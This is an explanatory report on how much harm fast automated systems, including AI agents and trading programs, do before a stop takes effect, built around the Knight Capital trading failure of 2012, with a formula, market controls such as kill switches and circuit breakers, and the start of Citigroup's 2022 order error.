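# Harm done before a stop takes effect: Knight Capital, market circuit breakers and fast AI agents

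## How to measure the harm done before a stop

Trading programs, autonomous weapons and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf by operating other software) can act far faster than the people who supervise them. When one goes wrong, the usual remedy is to switch it off, but this limits harm only once the shutdown takes effect. Whatever the system did before then stands unless somebody can reverse it. Stop latency is the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until it ends.

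Stop latency depends a good deal on whether a person or a machine does the stopping. On 1 August 2012, staff at the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that was sending orders to the market. This figure is from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a much faster intervention on 6 May 2010. A computer at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in a falling market for futures (contracts whose value, in this case, followed a share index), and prices stabilised once trading resumed. The five seconds is the length of the pause and not a stop latency, and one very large sale had been running for some 13 minutes before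 it. But the computer acted automatically when prices crossed a limit the exchange had set in advance, so nobody had to notice the trouble or decide how to respond.

### Noticing, deciding, acting

When people stop a system, the latency has three parts. Noticing lasts until a person or a monitoring program detects that the system is misbehaving. Deciding covers working out what is wrong, choosing a remedy and finding someone with the authority to order it. Acting runs from that order until the system stops, including any communication delay.

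Deciding can take much longer than noticing. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes several such accidents. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to trace the strange instrument readings to their source. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disengaged on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misread the aircraft's behaviour until it stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard.

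These crews had to bring a machine back to a safe state, which is harder than pressing an off switch. Someone prepared to switch a machine off without knowing the cause can skip most of the deciding. An organisation has to settle beforehand whether staff may do that. The answer is not obviously yes, because a false stop (one that comes when nothing was wrong, or that does more harm than continuing would have done) causes harm of its own.

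Preparation cannot make people react faster than their reflexes allow. In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie puts the fastest human reaction at around 140 milliseconds, even to a stimulus as simple as a sudden sound. One London trading platform could by then process an order in 124 microseconds, so it could process more than 1,100 orders, one after another, in the time a person took to react.

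Regulators have set a specific time limit for only a small part of the latency. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority applies to firms that trade by algorithm, requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. After the alert, firms need only have a process for remedial action "as soon as possible". The five-second limit therefore doesn't include the time a person takes to read the alert and believe it.

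### The harm formula

The harm rate is how much harm a system does per unit of time while it is failing. Residual harm is harm that remains or keeps growing after the system has stopped. With these two terms the whole account fits on one line:

*total harm = harm rate summed over the stop latency + residual harm − what people can undo*

In symbols, with $h(t)$ for the harm rate at time $t$, $L$ for the stop latency, $R$ for residual harm and $U$ for the harm undone:

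$$H = \int_0^{L} h(t)\,dt + R - U, \qquad L = L_{\text{notice}} + L_{\text{decide}} + L_{\text{act}}$$

The unit can be dollars, deleted files or wrongly struck targets, so long as it stays the same throughout.

Residual harm is the easiest term to overlook. In Scharre's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the reactor shut itself down within seconds, ending the chain reaction. But the core kept producing heat and needed a steady flow of water. A valve had stuck open and let a third of the water escape, and the operators did not discover this until two hours and 20 minutes into the accident. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

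Suppose a faulty trading program loses 1 million dollars a minute, and its owners need six minutes to notice, three to decide and one to act. They lose 10 million over those ten minutes. If they lose another 2 million selling what the program bought and recover 1.5 million from cancelled trades, the total loss is 10.5 million. Each minute cut from the latency saves 1 million, whether it comes from noticing, deciding or acting.

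Now suppose that the program loses 10,000 dollars in the first minute and that the loss per minute then doubles every minute. After $n$ minutes the sum is $10{,}000 \times (2^n - 1)$ dollars. At ten minutes that comes to 10.23 million, nearly the same as in the steady case. On either side of ten minutes the two failures look nothing alike (the table leaves out residual harm and recoveries):

| Stop latency | Steady loss (dollars) | Doubling loss (dollars) |
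|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 million | 30,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5 million | 310,000 |
| 9 minutes | 9 million | 5.11 million |
| 10 minutes | 10 million | 10.23 million |
| 11 minutes | 11 million | 20.47 million |
| 15 minutes | 15 million | 327.67 million |

Stopping at nine minutes instead of ten halves the doubling loss. Stopping at five removes 97% of it, but only half of the steady loss. A faster stop therefore helps most when harm compounds, because the last minutes before the stop add far more harm than the early ones.

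A doubling failure looks harmless for a long time. Suppose an alarm goes off when losses reach 1 million dollars, and the owners need four minutes after it to decide and act. With the steady failure, the alarm goes off after one minute and the final loss is 5 million. With the doubling failure, it goes off in the seventh minute, and the loss then doubles four more times, to about 16 million. Setting the alarm at half a million would roughly halve the final loss from the doubling failure, but would reduce the loss from the steady one by only a tenth.

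The harm from a real failure can't keep doubling for ever, because the program eventually runs out of money, files or ammunition. After that, the timing of the stop makes little difference.

### Harm that a later stop cannot reach

A program that wrongly deletes 1,000 files at 100 a second finishes in ten seconds. On the computer's timescale this is gradual harm, which builds up action by action, so a check that stopped the program after one second would save 900 files. An owner who needs a minute to react would save none, just as if the program had deleted them all in a single action. The first term of the formula is the same whether the owner takes a minute or an hour.

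Other harms are done by a single action, such as a payment to the wrong account, a password posted in public or a missile strike. Any stop after the action comes too late to prevent the harm. People can block the action beforehand, limit the remaining harm or try to undo the damage, but for a missile strike only blocking it helps much.

Blocking can work even when it comes very late, as long as the harm has not begun. Scharre cites an American air strike over Serbia on 17 April 1999, in which an officer was remotely steering a weapon towards a suspected radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's camera became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

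The same fault can produce either kind of harm, depending on the machine it is in. Scharre compares several weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking software. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the operator has already picked. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and dives onto whatever radar it finds. Each can hit only one target. If the software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the operator can refrain from launching more, though it may be impossible to recall a Harpy already in the air. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no need for approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, so stopping it halfway through would still prevent the remaining strikes.

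### Damage potential and three kinds of human control

Scharre defines damage potential as the amount of damage a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator could correct it. It depends on the system's inherent hazard and on the time from failure to corrective action. Inherent hazard depends on the system's task and where it operates. A self-driving car is more hazardous than a toaster, and more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the geographic reach.

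Damage potential is a forecast of the formula's first term, the harm rate summed over the stop latency, with a ceiling where the ammunition runs out. It does not include residual harm or repair, so the total harm can be large even when the damage potential is modest. It also describes only one machine. Identical copies share the same flaws, so Scharre asks militaries to consider the aggregate damage potential of every system of a type in operation at once. Thousands of copies of a program may well make precisely the same mistake in the same way, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

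The time to corrective action depends in turn on the kind of human control, of which Scharre distinguishes three:

- With a human in the loop (semi-autonomous operation), the machine performs a task, then halts and waits for approval before it continues. A fault can do about one action's worth of harm before a person has a chance to withhold the next approval.
- With a human on the loop (supervised operation), the machine carries on unless a person intervenes. The harm runs for the full time that the person needs to notice, decide and act.
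- With a human out of the loop (fully autonomous operation), nobody can observe and intervene in time, and the harm runs until the machine finishes or exhausts itself.

These categories don't depend on how clever the machine is. A household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, unless the owner can watch and adjust it by phone, in which case it is supervised.

Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee much by itself. On 24 March 2003, the human operator of an American Patriot air defence battery accepted the system's identification of a British Tornado aircraft as a missile, and the battery shot the plane down, killing its crew. Scharre argues that human operators were still useful because they could halt the battery once its errors became apparent, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more aircraft. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible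 because Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

On-the-loop supervision is even more fragile because it depends on speed. Scharre calls the chance to grab the wheel of an autonomous car in dense highway traffic "merely the illusion of control", particularly for a driver who is not paying attention. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes on-the-loop oversight of weapons as collapsing under realistic conditions, because operators defer to the machine and have too little time to do otherwise. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Department of War should define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a lethal autonomous weapon. On that view, much of the useful control comes before the stop latency begins.

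### Where market controls act

Financial markets have built controls for several points in this sequence. An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Investors usually send their orders to a broker, a firm with access to the markets, which chooses where to send them, according to the SEC's *Executing an Order*. One destination is an exchange. FINRA (2025), the body that oversees American brokers, describes an exchange as a marketplace that quotes current bid and ask prices. The bid is the price buyers offer, and the ask is the price sellers want.

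Execution happens when the exchange's computer matches a buy order with a sell order and carries out the trade. Until then, the sender can generally cancel the order, but afterwards the trade is complete and involves another party. A firm's position is the shares or contracts it holds as a result of its trades, or owes after selling what it did not own. The firm loses money when the price of shares it holds falls, or when the price of shares it owes rises, because it still has to buy the shares it owes.

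Buying interest and selling interest are the orders waiting to buy and to sell. A large seller uses up the highest-priced buy orders first and then has to accept lower prices. A program that sells in error can therefore do more damage per share the longer it runs, which moves its harm rate from the steady example towards the doubling one.

A pre-action limit, or pre-trade control, acts before an order leaves the firm. The FCA's rules require automatic blocks on orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes. They also require a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, lists maximum order size and maximum intraday position among such controls. A thousand small wrong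 orders can each pass a limit on order size, and only a limit on their total size or their number will block them.

A circuit breaker acts on the market itself once prices or orders cross a set threshold. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the version that the SEC approved in June 2010, which required exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price had swung by 10% in the preceding five. Nobody has to notice the problem or decide to stop trading, but some damage is always done before prices reach the threshold. The halt also applies to every trader in that share, including those who did nothing wrong.

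A kill switch cuts off one trader, program or AI agent that has already begun to act. Under the FCA's rules, it must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA (2017), the European Union's markets regulator, interprets the same requirement as the ability to withdraw outstanding orders from any or all trading venues. The switch makes it quick to carry out a decision to stop, but unless software triggers it, a person must first notice the fault and decide to use it. It also has no effect on executed trades, so the firm still holds the shares its program bought and owes any it sold without owning them. The rules separately require firms to plan for managing these remaining positions.

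## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: 45 minutes to stop a faulty program

Knight Capital carried out about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States in 2011 and 2012, partly for itself and partly for its customers. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, accounted for 1% or more of the national total. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, SMARS began buying and selling huge numbers of shares that no customer had ordered, and continued for about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the SEC's order of October 2013. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no hearing tested them, but they are consistent with the losses the firm reported.

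### How the fault worked

SMARS, Knight's order router, received customers' orders, which Knight called "parent" orders, from other parts of the firm's trading system. It split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. For a customer who wanted to buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. Knight's system had to count the shares bought so that SMARS would stop at 1,000.

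Knight's staff disabled that counter in a disused part of the program and later switched the disused part back on by accident. This took four steps over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg. It left the code on its servers, where an order could still set it off.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. The counter had told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move, so nobody found out that it would now never stop.
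3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was to launch on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. On a server with the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new scheme. On a server with the old code, "yes" still meant "run Power Peg".
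4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the servers in stages but missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It kept sending child orders, which the trading venues executed, because nothing in the old code registered that the parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system did register this, but did not pass the information to SMARS.

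The SEC's order doesn't explain why anyone would write a function that kept repeating orders. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account based on public sources and insiders' recollections, describes Power Peg as a tool for traders who wanted to keep an offer open at a fixed price. Each time somebody accepted the offer, SMARS renewed it, up to a very large total. The writer calls the account second- or third-hand, and some details differ from the SEC's: it gives the number of servers as ten instead of eight, and it attributes the missed server to an installation script that failed without reporting an error. The SEC's version is safer to rely on for such details because it is based on a formal investigation.

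If Knight had avoided any one of the four steps, the router would not have gone out of control that morning. The last was the easiest to catch, because in the SEC's view a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

### Ninety-seven e-mails before the opening

Some of that morning's orders were for trading before the official opening at 9:30. SMARS processed those too, and from about 8:01 an internal system sent automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

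The first e-mail arrived 89 minutes before the harm began at 9:30. Stop latency is measured from 9:30, so it excludes those minutes. But if Knight had noticed the fault during that time, it could have held back the new orders for a day and lost very little.

The staff's failure to act on these e-mails is understandable. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them. Anyone who did would still have needed to know that Power Peg was a function retired nine years earlier, and that a message calling it "disabled" was a reason to worry. The SEC describes the e-mails as a potential opportunity to fix the problem, which seems fair.

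### A few minutes to notice, most of the rest to decide

People noticed the problem very quickly once the market had opened. Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, 2012) quoted the NYSE's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, as saying that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes". By the third minute, trading in all NYSE stocks was 116% above the previous week's average.

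| Time | Event | Part of the latency |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Staff receive 97 e-mails about the fault | None yet (a missed chance to notice) |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending repeated orders | Harm begins |
| Within minutes | Senior staff see the positions, and the NYSE contacts Knight | Noticing |
| Until shortly before 10:15 | Staff look for the source and try to repair SMARS while it trades | Deciding |
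| About 10:15 | Knight shuts down its trading | Acting |

Only the first and last times in the table are reliable enough to calculate with. If we guess that noticing the problem took five minutes and shutting the program down took one, deciding took the other 39 of the 45 minutes, or 87%. Deciding would still be the longest stage under any other reasonable guess.

The cause was hard to find because the unwanted shares went into what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including executed trades that the firm's systems could not match to an open customer order. Staff could see the total growing but could not quickly tell which program it came from. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they first suspected the firm's trading algorithms and switched off the new and experimental ones. They traced the problem to SMARS only later, using error logs.

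Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working and restoring the earlier version. Going back to the previous version is a normal response when software fails just after an update, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the engineers hoped to continue trading on a version they believed to be good. But the fault was in the old code. Incoming orders still carried the flag set to "yes", and seven more servers now read it as an instruction to run Power Peg. If Knight spread its orders evenly over the servers, the share of flagged orders that triggered the fault rose from one in eight to all.

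The time of the repair is not public. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the NYSE peaked at 9:58, at about six times the recent average. That is consistent with a repair shortly before 9:58 but doesn't prove it.

The failed repair was part of deciding rather than acting, because nobody had yet ordered SMARS to stop. Staff were looking for the cause, which they needed to know to repair SMARS but not to disconnect it from the market. Knight could have had a rule, for instance, that staff must disconnect any program whose trades nobody could explain within two minutes. It had no such rule, nor any other procedure to guide staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to solve the problem during live trading.

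Without a rule, anyone who stopped the trading would have had to shut down one of the largest trading firms in the country on their own judgment, possibly over a minor fault, so it isn't surprising that people tried to repair the program first. Traders at other firms were still astonished by the delay. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai, an analyst, said that every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch as a last resort.

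### Why Knight's own limits did not stop the orders

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total position in the 33 Account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. SMARS therefore kept sending orders after the account exceeded it.

The firm's main tool for monitoring risk was a screen called PMON, which showed positions after trades had taken place. It depended entirely on a person watching it, because it sent no automatic alert when an account went over its limit. It didn't display the limits either, so the viewer had to know them. PMON also ran late when trading was heavy, and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate. In the formula, PMON could shorten only the time to notice, not the time to decide or act.

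Most of Knight's pre-action limits were in the wrong place. The systems that received customers' orders and passed them to SMARS all had checks for errors, but the customers' orders on 1 August were ordinary. The fault arose in SMARS itself, the last program before the market, and Knight had no check there that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault, since 212 orders were going in and millions were coming out.

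SMARS did apply one check, which stopped buy orders from being priced more than 9.5% above the best offer and sell orders more than 9.5% below the best bid. The check did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212. It would probably not have helped much anyway, because most individual orders had unremarkable prices and the problem was the number of orders.

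Knight already had software that stopped certain strategies of one of its trading groups when losses passed a limit. Its router, SMARS, had no such software, and Knight's 2011 review of its controls did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it suffered a much smaller loss. One of its trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and mistakenly kept using it to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed how that system worked and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, in the regulator's first case under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders before sending them.

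### Why the exchange's halts did not end the episode

While Knight's staff looked for the cause, the NYSE was pausing trading in some of the shares. Financial Advisor reported that automatic circuit breakers halted at least six stocks, including China Cord Blood, which had risen by more than 150%, and Molycorp, which had fallen by almost 18%. A trader on the exchange floor said NYSE staff also slowed trading in stocks where they saw strange prices. Price jumps came so often and in so many stocks at once that the staff missed some.

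But each halt covered only one company's shares, and Knight was sending orders in 154 stocks. While one was paused, SMARS could keep trading the other 153.

The halts were also triggered by price moves, while Knight's error was mainly in the quantity it traded. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-37* (2011) explains that the threshold of 10% in five minutes applied mainly to shares of large companies. Most other shares had to move by 30%, according to JD Supra. Knight could therefore build up a very large position in a heavily traded stock without triggering a halt. The SEC counted 37 stocks that moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, but not necessarily within five minutes.

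The exchange would have had to cut off Knight itself to end the episode from outside. Instead it telephoned or wrote to the firm, leaving the decision to Knight. Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No “Concrete Plan” to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules* reports that the industry brought several ideas to an SEC meeting after the event, including exchange-run kill switches.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said the halts had helped to limit the impact, in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). They plausibly protected people who might otherwise have bought China Cord Blood at more than twice its usual price. But at best they stopped Knight from trading a few of the many stocks in which it was losing money.

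### What 45 minutes of trading produced

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order, involving 397 million shares. At the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks (a long position) and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others (a short position).

Knight was long in some stocks and short in others, which made it less exposed to a general rise or fall in the market. But it could still lose on both sides once prices returned to normal, because its purchases had pushed up the shares it was buying and its sales had pushed down the shares it was selling. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and shot up above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

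The SEC found that some other traders in the same shares got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The totals below count only Knight's own losses.

Knight Capital (2012) announced on 2 August that it had lost about $440 million before tax in getting rid of the shares. The SEC's order gives the loss as "over $460 million". The figures differ mostly because Knight Capital announced the first one before the accounting was finished. In its third-quarter results, it reported a trading loss of $457.6 million and $3.5 million in professional fees, a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's figure matches that total, although the SEC describes all of it as a loss on the positions.

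Some reports give a much larger loss. Wagner's article opens by attributing a loss of $764.3 million to the software fault, but that figure was Knight's quarterly loss attributable to ordinary shareholders. Nearly half of it, $373.4 million, was an accounting entry for the cheap terms on which rescuers later bought into the firm. Another $143 million was a write-down for Knight's weaker brand and competitive position.

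With a loss of $460 million and positions of $6.65 billion (the long and short sides added together), the averages over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, are these:

| Quantity | Total | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million a minute |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $2.5 million a second |
| Executed trades | 4 million | 1,500 a second |

Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, arrived at the same $10 million a minute from the earlier figure.

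At $2.5 million a second, the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. If Knight had connected that limit to its orders, the episode could have ended before anyone at Knight noticed. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents for each dollar of unwanted positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have lost less than $140,000, and probably much less, because such a small position would hardly have moved prices.

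This calculation assumes that the positions grew at a constant rate, which they almost certainly did not. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that total NYSE volume was only 12% above average in the first minute and far higher half an hour later. But even if the positions had grown at a fiftieth of the average rate at first, the account would have reached the limit in about 40 seconds, well before people had worked out what was happening.

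It also assumes that the limit applied to these trades alone, but the account held other positions that would already have used up part of the $2 million. A strict limit might then have blocked legitimate business on a normal day, and Knight would have had to move the faulty trades to a separate account or set the limit higher. Even at $200 million, a hundred times the actual figure, the average rate would have reached the limit in 81 seconds, and the loss would have been around $14 million.

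To work, a position limit would have had to count orders still on their way to the market as well as completed trades. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that left out these outstanding orders. At 1,500 trades a second, a check that counted only completed trades would take effect after the position had passed the limit.

The uneven pace matters more for estimating how much a faster human stop would have saved. If NYSE volume is a fair guide to what SMARS was doing, Knight lost far more than the average of $10 million a minute around 9:58, and far less at 9:31 or 10:14. Stopping at 9:35 would have avoided nearly the whole loss, but stopping at 10:05 would have saved less than the $100 million that the average implies.

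Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 was $289 million, as Popper reports, or about $4.6 million per trading day. Shutting the entire firm for a day over a false alarm would therefore have cost it roughly as much in revenue as it lost in half a minute of the fault. If an early disconnection saved $400 million, that would have covered the revenue lost on more than 80 such days. This leaves out customers who might have moved to a more dependable broker, and nobody at Knight knew the rate of loss at the time. Even so, the comparison strongly favours disconnecting first and investigating afterwards.

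### Selling the shares

When SMARS stopped at about 10:15, Knight still had the shares. Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012), a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that the firm held about $7 billion of stocks at one point that day and had reduced this to about $4.6 billion by the close. This was residual harm, because the prices of the stocks SMARS had bought or sold could still move against Knight.

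SMARS had built up positions at an average of about $148 million a minute, and Knight unwound them much more slowly. If it began as soon as the orders stopped, it had 345 minutes until the market closed at four o'clock and got rid of about $7 million a minute, roughly a twentieth of the earlier rate. Selling faster would have pushed prices down further and increased the loss.

Knight couldn't wait for better prices. Regulators require brokers to hold capital against the risk of the shares they own, and Knight's positions were so large that it would not have been allowed to open the next morning if it had kept them, so it needed a buyer overnight. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, the investment bank Goldman Sachs agreed to take the shares at a discount. On 2 August Knight announced that it had traded out of the entire position.

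Popper writes that the losses appear to have arisen at this stage, when Knight sold overvalued shares back into the market at lower prices. The losses became final then, but a good part of the damage was already done by 10:15, because Knight had paid inflated prices and could not have got its money back however it sold. Knight's announcements and accounts give only the final loss of $457.6 million. Without knowing what the positions were worth at 10:15, we can't tell how much was already lost by then and how much came from the hurried sale and the discount. The figure of $10 million a minute therefore assigns to the 45 minutes a loss that partly happened in the following hours. It measures what each minute of delay eventually cost, which is more useful for deciding how fast a stop has to be than the rate at which the firm was losing money at the time.

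### Which trades the exchange cancelled

An exchange can cancel a trade after it happens, and this was the only real way to undo Knight's trades. The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks, according to The Trade. It cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 in six of them: Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. The trades in the other 142 stocks stood.

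The exchange was applying its Rule 128, on "clearly erroneous executions", which regulators had narrowed two years earlier. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier levels (SEC, Federal Register, 2010). In September 2010 the SEC approved amendments intended to set clearer standards and "curtail discretion" (Federal Register, 2012). Under the new standards, whether a trade could be cancelled depended on how far its price was from a reference price. For trades connected with a halt in a single stock, Financial Planning gives the distance as at least 10% for shares priced at $25 or less, 5% for shares up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones.

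This rule was a poor fit for Knight's mistake because it tests whether a price is absurd, and most of Knight's unintended trades were at believable prices.

The SEC refused Knight's request for relief. An Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2012) quotes the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, as saying that he respected the decision but that "by any definition this was an error". He had a point, since Knight had evidently not intended to take on $6.65 billion in share positions. Schapiro replied, according to Financial Planning, that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from the firm's technology mistakes.

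Her position is stronger. Each of those 4 million trades had another party, who couldn't have known that the order came from a faulty program. If the trades had been cancelled, someone who sold shares to Knight at 9:40 and used the money to buy others would have owned both. Cancelling would have moved part of the loss from Knight, which caused it, to thousands of other people. Other firms would also have learned that they could count on a refund, and would have had less reason to install their own limits.

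### How rescuers saved the firm

By the end of 2 August, Knight had no unwanted shares left, but it was in danger of collapse. Its share price fell 32% on Wednesday, the day of the error, and another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58. Customers began to send their orders elsewhere, and a broker that customers and trading partners no longer trust can run out of cash within days. Two large customers, TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, came back on Friday, after Knight arranged emergency financing to stay open that day.

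On Monday 6 August a group led by the investment bank Jefferies invested $400 million in Knight Capital. In a notice about the deal, the company described a liquidity crisis that would have threatened its ability to operate if not dealt with immediately (Knight Capital, 2012). The investors received preferred shares, which they could exchange for ordinary shares at $1.50 each, well below the market price. Once exchanged, these would make up about 73% of the company, leaving existing shareholders with the rest.

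The rescue replaced most of the lost capital, but Knight also lost business. Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, says that the firm received fewer orders after the event and lost some clients. Shareholders were also suing the firm. In July 2013 it combined with another trading company, GETCO, under the name KCG Holdings.

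## Checks that block an order before it is sent: the Market Access Rule and Citigroup's 2022 error

The law already required the most important checks that Knight Capital lacked on 1 August 2012. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with part of it from 14 July 2011 and all of it from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's router, SMARS, began repeating orders. Enforcement had also started. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists a case that Nasdaq brought in December 2011 against Jefferies, the bank that later led Knight's rescue.

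### What the rule requires

The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue. It covers them when they trade with their own money, when they trade for customers, and when they let customers send orders under the broker's identity. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, sets out the main financial checks:

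- A broker must block orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is outside set limits or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. It has to check orders one at a time and also over short periods.
- A broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance. This limit applies to the total for each customer and for the firm. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) adds finer limits, for instance by sector or security, where appropriate.

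Both checks have to run before an order enters the market. A screen that shows positions after the trades, like the one Knight relied on, can't satisfy the rule however closely people watch it. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, adopted a similar requirement for futures brokers in 2012, according to its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015).

The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own, which must be "reasonably designed" to control its risks. The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. When Knight went through these steps, its staff mostly listed the checks the firm already had, confirmed that they worked and concluded that this was enough. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is less than certifying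 that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was unintentional.

The table shows where each check would have acted on an order passing through Knight:

| Point in the order's path | Required check | What Knight had | Effect of a working check on 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival from a customer | Errors in price or size | Working checks | None, because the 212 customer orders were ordinary |
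| Exit from SMARS to the market | Errors and duplicates | A price check that did not cover these orders | Blocks repeats once a customer's order is complete |
| Firm-wide total, before any order leaves | Capital limit | A $2 million account limit that could not block anything | Blocks further orders once the total passes the limit |

The check at the exit from SMARS would have been the better of the two missing checks, because it would have blocked only the repeated orders and let the rest of Knight's business continue. The other, a firm-wide capital limit, could have stopped everything, but it would have worked whatever the cause of the fault, including causes nobody had thought of.

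The SEC also read the rule as requiring clear guidance for Knight's technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Citigroup's order for $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company made a typing error when entering an order. Citigroup's automatic checks, applied at several stages, stopped most of the order but not all of it. Two regulators published detailed accounts, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

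A client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on an index of shares worldwide. Citigroup would buy them, and would then lose money if shares fell. To hedge part of this risk, a Citigroup trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

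The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. The software calculated this value from the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warning messages, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could have cancelled the whole order, but instead overrode the warnings that could be overridden. A final window showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

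Most of this went to an algorithm that sells a large order in small pieces over the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. Within 14 minutes it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes after the sales began, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
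|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Warnings and final confirmation | None | $196 billion |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
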